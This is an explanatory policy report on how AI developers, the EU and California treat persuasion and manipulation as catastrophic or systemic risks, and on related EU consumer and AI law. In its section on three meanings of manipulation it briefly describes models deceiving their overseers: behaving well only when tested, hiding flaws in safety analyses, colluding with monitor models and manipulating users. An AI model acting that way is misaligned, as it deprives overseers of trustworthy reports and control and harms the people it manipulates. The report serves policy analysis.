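# Why persuasion and manipulation appear on some lists of catastrophic AI risks and not on others

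## What persuasion, manipulation and catastrophic risk mean in AI policy

The companies that build the most capable AI models, and some of the governments that regulate them, keep lists of the gravest harms those models could cause. Nearly all of the lists include chemical and biological weapons. Most include cyberattack and loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The lists differ on whether to include manipulation, as four decisions made within six months in 2025 showed.

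On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks in a new version of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 10 July, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI whose signatories must assess "harmful manipulation" in every model covered by its safety chapter. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own list on 22 September. A week later, California enacted SB 53 (2025), a law on catastrophic risks from AI whose definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

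### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through communication, including honest argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes it more narrowly as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and describes manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. Deception means leading someone to believe something false. Manipulation includes deception, but also influence that works by exploiting people's weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, so it can happen without any false statements.

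Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should start taking a dietary supplement. If it sets out the trial results, side effects and price, and she decides to buy, it has persuaded her. If it invents a trial, it has deceived her. If it says only true things but brings up her mother's early death from heart disease in every reply until she places an order, it has manipulated her.

Helen King of Google DeepMind also uses a health decision to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that supplies facts for a well-informed choice with one that uses fear to push the user into a choice that damages their health. King defines beneficial persuasion as helping people choose in their own interest and harmful manipulation as tricking them into harmful choices. These definitions depend on the result, while Simon's depends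 only on the method, so the two accounts differ when a bad method has a good result. If a chatbot frightens a smoker into quitting with made-up statistics, that is manipulation on Simon's account but not harmful manipulation on King's, because quitting did the smoker no harm. Neither definition clearly covers a chatbot that openly argues someone into a ruinous investment using accurate figures.

Testers have trouble separating persuasion from manipulation because the easiest thing to measure is how much people's opinions change. Researchers ask people what they think, let them talk to a model, and ask again. A shift of ten points looks the same whether the model argued honestly or made things up. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the transcripts and judge the tactics. King reports that Google DeepMind measured both efficacy, meaning whether the model changed minds, and propensity,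 meaning how often it tried manipulative tactics. Both measures are needed because a model can try these tactics often and fail, or change minds without using them.

People can disagree about whether a tactic is manipulative. An appeal to fear is manipulation if the danger is exaggerated and good advice if the danger is real, so whoever counts such appeals has to know the facts of the topic. Factual arguments are also hard to judge. Simon recounts a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, with more than 42,000 participants, in which models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive. This is honest persuasion if the facts are true and fairly chosen, but a person can hardly check a dozen of them during a quick conversation. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, and King says success in one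 domain did not predict success in another. A single score for how manipulative a model is would therefore mean little.

People who draft statutes face an even harder problem, because a company needs to know in advance what the law forbids and a court has to decide afterwards, from evidence, whether it was broken. Whether a message bypassed someone's judgement depends on what happened in that person's mind. Advertisements, campaign speeches and charity appeals all work on feelings, so a rule broad enough to cover a manipulative chatbot might cover them too. Fraud is easier to legislate against because a court can examine the false statement and the loss. SB 53 covers deception in the form of fraud in one place, by including theft by false pretense among the autonomous acts of a model that can amount to a catastrophic risk.

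### What a place on the list brings

There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic" harm. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is far higher, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives no number. A footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic" and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. EU law uses the term "systemic risk" instead, which covers harm to fundamental rights and society as well as to life and property.

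Listing a capability starts a set procedure, whatever the criteria for listing it. OpenAI calls a listed capability a Tracked Category. For each one, its staff write a threat model, which explains how the capability could lead to severe harm, and set two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model at High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI releases it, while a model at Critical must have them while it is still in development. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for going ahead. The company makes all these commitments to itself and the public, and its leadership can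 overrule the panel.

The first, beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), on a scale from low to critical. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion when the company stopped evaluating it specifically. OpenAI also keeps a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities it wants to understand better before it sets thresholds, but that list doesn't include persuasion either.

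OpenAI kept other controls. It forbids the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates misuse such as influence operations (coordinated, usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion or behaviour), and has rules on political manipulation in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. These controls may prevent a good deal of harm, but they do not set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back. Such a threshold is the practical difference between a listed risk and an unlisted one.

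Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a similar procedure based on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. "Early warning" tests estimate how close a model is to one of these levels, and their alert thresholds should go off before the model reaches it. Once a model reaches the level, staff have to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body has to accept it before external release. The company also recommends how well developers should protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft.

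The EU's Code puts comparable steps in a legal setting. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four specified risks, run state-of-the-art evaluations for each, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the estimate with risk tiers they defined beforehand. They may release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. Developers decide for themselves what is acceptable, and CSET criticises how little they have to publish, since summaries are required only under limited conditions. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it bind any developer of a model that poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

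The European system can still cover a risk outside the four specified ones. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must consider a broader set of risk types when they look for further systemic risks, including potential harm to democratic processes.

In California, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the scope of a large developer's duties under the law. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework, set thresholds, apply mitigations and summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law doesn't require it to test for harms outside the definition or disclose the results, though it may choose to. Other laws, such as those on fraud or consumer protection, still apply.

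Some developers have no list of catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies in late 2025 and found no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Three meanings of "AI manipulation"

People who argue over whether manipulation belongs on these lists are often talking about different things.

Persuasion and manipulation can mean **mass influence on the public**, where someone uses a model to shift opinion or behaviour across a population, for example by running thousands of fake accounts before an election. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from 2026, describes harmful manipulation largely in these terms and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The intent comes from a person or a state. The damage is to a public or a vote, and there may be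 no individual who can show an injury.

**Harm to individual users** happens within a conversation. A chatbot might persuade someone to make a bad health decision, hand over their savings or, in one of Simon's examples, join a cult. A fraudster may have set the chatbot up to do this, but a model can also use manipulative tactics that nobody asked for, which is why Google DeepMind's propensity tests included runs without any instruction to manipulate. Google DeepMind's critical capability level also focuses on conversations, covering changes in belief and behaviour over the course of a person's interactions with the model. It requires harm "at severe scale", so serious harm to one user would not be enough, though harm to a very large number might be. At that scale, harm to users begins to overlap with mass influence.

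The remaining meaning is **influence on developers and overseers**, in which the model manipulates the people who train, test and supervise it. For example, it might behave well only when it detects a test, or write a safety analysis that hides a flaw.

The documents that leave out manipulation of the public do cover manipulation of the people and systems that oversee AI. OpenAI's Research Category "Undermining Safeguards" includes deception and collusion with the models that monitor other models. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy raises the concern that AI systems inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. It is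 therefore wrong to say that these policies ignore manipulation altogether, though the complaint has more force when it is about voters and users.

The same skill may serve all three purposes. A model that can persuade a customer to hand over money might also persuade an engineer to grant it access. But the defences differ. A team that watches for networks of fake accounts can catch an influence operation, but it won't detect a model that misleads its own testers.

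### Which documents name manipulation

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a voluntary policy, in which the company gives its own view of the gravest risks, and a compliance document, in which it explains to regulators how it meets its legal duties. Both companies name harmful manipulation as a risk category in the compliance document but not in the voluntary policy. OpenAI calls its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach, and says its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies the Preparedness Framework to specific regulations. Anthropic divides its Responsible Scaling Policy from its Frontier Compliance Framework in much the same way.

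Anthropic's description of the compliance framework has also changed. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) also included harmful manipulation when describing the same framework.

| Document | What it is | Does it name manipulation as a risk category? | Does it set a threshold for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
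| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Yes, as one of four specified risks | Developers must define their own risk tiers |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Voluntary company policy | No; OpenAI removed persuasion in this version | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Compliance document | Yes | No; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
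| State of California, SB 53, September 2025 | State law | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 version | Company policy | Yes | Yes, one exploratory critical capability level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 version | Voluntary company policy | No | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Compliance document | Yes | Anthropic describes a tiered system for the risks it lists |

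## European law on manipulation before the AI Code

The EU adopted a general ban on unfair selling in 2005, twenty years before the Code of Practice listed harmful manipulation as a risk for AI developers to assess. EU lawmakers reused much of the ban's wording in later rules on online platforms and AI systems. Over the same period, they went from protecting customers against traders to protecting elections against the design of whole services.

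An example helps to compare the laws. A recently widowed man talks to a companion chatbot every evening and has told it about his wife's death. The chatbot starts saying that it misses the sound of his voice and that voice calls require a €30-a-month subscription. It brings this up every night until he pays. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, writes that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT and that a significant share already rely on it for emotional support. Goutbeek worries that OpenAI's January 2026 decision to put advertising in ChatGPT gives the company a reason to exploit that reliance.

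### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005) prohibits traders from using unfair practices on consumers. A practice is unfair if it both falls short of the skill and care expected of an honest trader and is likely to "materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a "transactional decision", such as buying, paying for or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

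Courts apply this test to an imaginary average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. They don't need survey evidence of how real customers reacted. If a trader could have foreseen that a practice would distort the behaviour only of a group made vulnerable by infirmity, age or credulity, they apply the test to the average member of that group instead.

Under the Directive, a practice can be misleading if its overall presentation deceives, even when every statement in it is correct. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure. To decide whether a trader used any of these, a court considers how persistent the trader was and whether they knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, including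 product placement, incentives and exaggerated claims that nobody would take literally.

The widower has a good case for undue influence, because his bereavement is a grave misfortune and the chatbot was persistent. But the law requires the trader to be aware of the misfortune, and perhaps no employee has read the widower's messages. In 2005 the drafters had no reason to consider whether a company is aware of what its software has read. An authority can stop a practice without proving intention, negligence or actual loss, which helps his case. The Directive's annex also bans some practices in all circumstances, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. A chatbot that said it would be deleted unless he subscribed would come close to breaking that rule.

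All of this depends on a link to a product. If the same chatbot talked him out of voting, the Directive would not apply.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers decisions unrelated to buying. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are often called "dark patterns", and a common example is a cancellation button hidden several menus deep.

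The ban applies only to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public, and it excludes practices that the 2005 Directive or data protection law already covers. It therefore does little for the widower. His chatbot talks only to him, so the app may not count as a platform, and the Directive already covers pressure to buy a subscription.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act was a closer precedent for the AI Code. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how fake accounts and automated activity could make the risks worse, and Article 35 requires them to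 reduce the risks they find.

A foreseeable effect on the public is enough to trigger a company's duty under Article 34, and the company can breach that duty just by failing to look for such effects. A regulator doesn't have to show that the platform changed any voter's mind.

### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, bans a short list of AI practices. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever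 is higher.

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, was narrower in most respects.

| Element | Proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, under (a) | Subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness | Also purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Vulnerability, under (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
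| Purpose | The system is used "in order to" distort behaviour | Distortion can be the objective or merely the effect |
| Effect on the decision | Not specified | Under (a), the person is less able to make an informed decision and decides differently as a result |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, including financial harm |

In the Council's position of December 2022, the member states extended the bans to unintended effects and to social and economic vulnerability. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques in June 2023, along with the requirement of significant harm. Without the Parliament's change, Article 5(1)(a) would hardly have applied to chatbots, because a user can read everything a chatbot writes and little of it is subliminal.

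The Parliament's test for an impaired decision repeats the 2005 Directive's definition of material distortion almost word for word, but leaves out "consumer" and "transactional", so it can apply to any decision, including how to vote. But unlike the Directive, the Act requires significant harm.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices, which distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. According to the guidelines, persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people weigh it and decide for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation usually works covertly and undermines a person's autonomy. Recital 29 of the Act adds that common advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

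The guidelines also discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers it lawful because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit outweighs it. The Act's prohibition, like Helen King's definition of harmful manipulation, depends on the result as well as the method.

Article 5(1)(b) does not help the widower. The guidelines exclude loneliness from the vulnerabilities it covers because anyone can be lonely, whatever their social or economic situation. They add that exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a). A chatbot that claims to miss someone may well be using a deceptive technique, but €30 a month is probably not significant harm. He would have a better case if the chatbot had talked him out of his savings, or if the harm to his mental health had built up over months. Consumer law currently gives him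 a better claim than the AI Act does.

The harm requirement is also an obstacle in cases about elections. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, argues in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) that it is very hard to show significant harm and a direct causal link between an AI system and that harm, and it found little help in the Commission's guidelines. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the Act also covers harm that is only "reasonably likely". But it is still hard to say what harm a voter suffers by voting differently after reading a misleading message, even if thousands of such votes change the result.

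### The 2026 review and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May and recommended no change to either ban on manipulation. Commission staff had consulted the member states and the public and gone through 3,791 incidents from an OECD database.

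Many of the incidents were political disinformation campaigns, mostly using deepfakes. The Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) or (b) might cover some of the systems involved if all the conditions were met. It decided that AI-generated personas for political messaging, which some respondents wanted to ban, did not meet the threshold for a ban. It said companion and mental-health chatbots could fall under the existing bans if they manipulate users or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and promised to monitor these chatbots closely.

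The review did find a gap in the law on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. The manipulation bans don't cover these, because the systems that produce them don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. The EU has since banned them separately, and the Commission announced that the ban on "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026.

The European Commission's review contains little about how well the manipulation bans work. When the Commission wrote it, the rules for enforcing the bans did not yet apply, and most member states thought it was too early to judge.

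The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It keeps the Directive's main tests and adds rules on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces borrows the language of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. If this becomes law, the widower's chatbot will not have to be a platform for the ban to apply.

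Two smaller changes would also help him. The proposal recognises that grave misfortune can make people vulnerable, as can age, disability or credulity. As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, it also counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A chatbot that made him feel guilty for logging off could then break the law without selling him anything. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report based on press accounts of a leaked draft, described further rules for chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

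Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission during its consultation that existing law deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*. The widower's case partly supports them, since the 2005 Directive gives him a claim, but he would have to persuade a court that the company knew about his grief. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, criticises the proposal for leaving too much to users. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

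### Can these tests apply to a general-purpose model?

Most of these tests apply to a particular relationship, typically between a trader and a consumer. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. One company can build it into a companion app, another can use it to tutor children, and a campaign can use it to write leaflets. Until someone puts it to a use like these, there is no product and no customer to mislead, so a court cannot apply the consumer tests.

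DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the Digital Services Act, proposed widening consumer law so that "commercial practices" would include all the influences, designs and interactions people meet online. The Commission did not go that far, and the new rules in the Digital Fairness Act still cover only commercial practices between businesses and consumers. The European Partnership for Democracy sees a similar problem in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover a system that influences elections only if someone intended it for that purpose. That intent is hard to prove when the system has many other uses.

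The Commission's guidelines answer part of this objection. They say companies should not release general-purpose systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. They also note that a system can use manipulative techniques nobody intended, for instance because it learned them from its training data. A developer therefore can't escape Article 5 just by saying that its chatbot was made for something else. But Article 5 requires significant harm, and it applies to finished systems rather than to the models inside them.

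During negotiations on the 2021 proposal, the legislators added separate rules for the models themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) of the Act defines as a risk specific to those models' high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so widely or because they harm, or could reasonably be expected to harm, society in general, fundamental rights, public security, safety or people's health. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the models.

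Recital 110, which helps to interpret this definition, lists negative effects on democratic processes, the spread of false content, and disinformation that threatens democratic values and human rights, alongside the familiar CBRN risks, cyberattacks and problems of control.

The definition resembles Article 34 of the Digital Services Act more than the bans in Article 5. A developer has to consider foreseeable effects on society, and no one needs to identify a victim or a purchase. The Code's drafters could therefore include manipulation but did not have to, since neither Article 3(65) nor recital 110 uses the word. An opponent could argue that manipulation is not specific to the most capable models, because fraudsters and advertisers manipulated people long before AI. The drafters could reply that the Act already recognised harm to democratic processes as a systemic risk, and that manipulating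 voters is an obvious way for a model to cause it.

A model that manipulated one widower into paying for a subscription would not count as a systemic risk, but it might if it used the same tactics on lonely people across hundreds of apps.

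## The EU Code of Practice: manipulation as one of four specified risks

The AI Act leaves many details of its rules on systemic risk to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, picked independent experts to chair four working groups and draft the Code. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. All four versions made manipulation a risk that developers must assess, but the chairs rewrote its definition during the drafting.

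### How the wording changed

The November draft called the category "persuasion and manipulation". Five weeks later, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, renamed it "large-scale, harmful manipulation". The March draft shortened this to "harmful manipulation". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues kept that name in the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, but by then the category's substance had changed more than its name.

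| Element | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model makes possible | Large-scale manipulation | "Strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |
| Target | Not specified; the examples concern elections and public debate | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Means | Capabilities such as autonomy, persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
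| Typical setting | Coordinated, sophisticated campaigns | Long exchanges, and influence that people cannot detect |
| What is at stake | Fundamental rights or democratic values | Democratic processes and fundamental rights |

The December definition describes a propaganda campaign. The final definition also covers a long private conversation with a single powerful official. It no longer names election interference, which was the leading example in December.

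The December draft also explained how the chairs chose the risks on their list. Some criteria came from the AI Act, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how quickly it spreads. Three practical criteria required that the risk be recognised in major international frameworks, that methods for assessing it exist or be reasonable to develop, and that someone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. The final text keeps a reference to international approaches but drops the two criteria about assessment.

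### Why discrimination lost its place

The final Code keeps four of the five compulsory risks on the December list: cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control (which the draft called loss of human oversight). The fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination, for example through the widespread use of a biased model in high-stakes automated decisions.

The March draft moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that recital 110 of the AI Act explicitly mentions discrimination and harm to privacy. In a joint letter available from CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft departed from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which recognizes risks to fundamental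 rights. They also argued that a Code that treats fundamental rights as optional would be a poor model for later technical standards.

The recital names discrimination and never uses the word manipulation, yet manipulation stayed on the compulsory list. One possible reason is that, under the chairs' criteria, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate as badly as a large one. Cheap models can also run fake accounts, so the same objection applies to manipulation, but it is at least plausible that a more capable model is better at changing people's minds.

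The final text partly addresses the critics' objections. When signatories look for further systemic risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination and privacy. The Code also counts discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk. A signatory may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, a conclusion the Code does not allow for manipulation.

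The chairs held workshops for developers, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 354 submissions from all stakeholders on the first draft and 336 on the second. Meta refused to sign the final Code, but its objection was that the Code as a whole went far beyond the AI Act. In a note in the December draft, the AI Office suggested that parts of the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for developers who sign the Code and those who don't.

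### What the definition covers

Appendix 1.4(4) of the Code defines harmful manipulation by what a model enables, so a developer has to consider what other people might do with its model, even if the model never manipulates anyone unprompted.

The Code does not define "strategic", which normally implies a plan, whether a person's or the model's. If a chatbot flatters its users only because flattery earned good ratings during training, its developer could argue that the definition does not apply because nobody planned the effect. For finished AI systems, Article 5 of the AI Act avoids this problem by also covering distortion that is merely an effect.

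"Distortion" recalls the 2005 consumer directive, but the Code does not repeat the directive's test of whether someone made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Code covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so a campaign that leaves millions of people misinformed could count even if none of them votes differently. The definition also does not require significant harm, despite the word "harmful" in the risk's name. It states only that manipulative capabilities "could undermine" democratic processes and fundamental rights.

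To count as this risk under the Code, manipulation must target a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker. Manipulating a single person therefore counts only if that person makes high-stakes decisions. The Code gives no examples of such people, but a general or a central banker would presumably qualify, and perhaps also the manager at an AI company who decides whether to release a model.

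Although persuasion is one of the three means, honest argument isn't harmful manipulation on a plain reading, because it doesn't distort anything. But the definition also includes models that significantly enhance "capabilities for persuasion", so developers have to assess persuasive ability in general, including the ability to argue honestly, to judge the narrower risk of harmful manipulation.

The definition places particular emphasis on influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect, and on "multi-turn interactions", meaning exchanges of many messages in which a model can learn what persuades a person. Neither is required, so a campaign that openly used AI could still count. However, the Code's glossary treats whatever follows the word "including" as a minimum, so a developer that tested only single messages, such as campaign leaflets, would probably fall short.

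The definition ends with "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as religion or ethnic origin. Nothing else in the four specified risks reflects the discrimination item.

### The Code's test for systemic risk

Appendix 1.1 sorts systemic risks into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.2 lists the characteristics that make a risk systemic. Three are essential and repeat the AI Act's definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

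Six more characteristics contribute to a finding of systemic risk but are not required. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or its reach. It may materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to cause disproportionate damage.

A covert campaign before a referendum would have most of the six contributing characteristics. A handful of operators could reach millions of people within days, and a country can rarely repeat the vote. The essential characteristics are harder to establish, especially the requirement that the risk be specific to the most capable models. A manipulated referendum could meet the requirement of an impact on the EU market, because under the AI Act that impact can come from negative effects on society.

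None of the nine characteristics involves a number of deaths or a sum of money. Manipulation can therefore appear alongside biological weapons on the EU's list, whereas California's definition would cover it only if it led to a certain number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A drawback of the Code's approach is that terms such as "significant impact" leave a lot to judgement.

Signatories use these characteristics to look for further systemic risks. They do not have to apply them to manipulation, because the Code already classifies it as systemic. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including a model's ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and its tendency to use that ability in harmful ways.

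### What a signatory has to do

Suppose a company that has signed the safety chapter is about to release a new model in Europe. Its staff first write risk scenarios. In one, a lobby group uses the model to run 5,000 online accounts posing as pensioners, each befriending undecided voters in the six weeks before a referendum. Under the Code, the number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate".

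The staff then gather evidence. They can read research, search incident databases, and interview experts and members of vulnerable groups. They must also run tests that are at least state of the art, including open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The testers must draw out the model's capabilities as fully as the lobby group could, for instance by fine-tuning it. Their results must be reproducible and a fair guide to what happens outside the test. This last requirement is difficult to meet for manipulation, because a volunteer who chats with a model for ten minutes is in a different position from a voter with a new online friend.

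The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate".

A company must also define measurable risk tiers for manipulation, based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. For other systemic risks, a company that finds tiers unsuitable can use a different criterion, but the Code does not allow this for the four specified risks. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached.

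Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. If it isn't, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

Independent outside evaluators with expertise in manipulation must also test the model. The company can skip this if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for unsuccessful searches could matter a good deal for manipulation if few outside groups have the necessary expertise.

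By the time of release, the company normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for going ahead, the results of all relevant tests and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. For manipulation, the samples may be more informative than the scores, because they let the AI Office judge the model's tactics directly. For its most capable models, the company usually has to update the report every six months.

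The Code's rules on serious incidents suit manipulation less well. A company must report its model's involvement in a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, in a serious cybersecurity breach within five and in a death within ten. A manipulated referendum has no category of its own. It might count as a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which the company must report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, but in the lobby group's scenario the company might never learn this.

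### The Signatory Taskforce

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently. A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), reported 29 signatories at the time, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The Taskforce discussed harmful manipulation at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, participants considered how to define realistic scenarios to guide model testing. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, proposed sorting the scenarios by the setting in which people encounter a model's output. CADE's examples of these settings include chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated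 content.

Sorting scenarios this way makes sense because the developer can see different things in each setting. Someone using the developer's own chatbot usually knows it is a machine, and the developer may be able to examine the conversation. If another company built the app, that company writes the instructions and may hold the records. Someone who reads a post attributed to an invented pensioner may not know that AI was involved, and the developer sees only the account that requested the text. A test that simulates a chatbot conversation provides little evidence about the last case.

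The Code requires signatories to start by producing scenarios for each risk. More than eight months after its publication, signatories were still discussing what a realistic manipulation scenario looks like.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with systemic risks more generally. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office presented ways to supplement pre-release tests with information about how people use a model after release. This information could be especially valuable for manipulation, which is hard to reproduce in a test.

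Participants at the meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer change its safety approach when competitors release potentially unsafe models. A company might argue, for example, that a persuasive new model adds little danger because a rival's equally persuasive model is already available to voters. The AI Office insisted that developers use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

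### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models has to deal with all four specified risks. It had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

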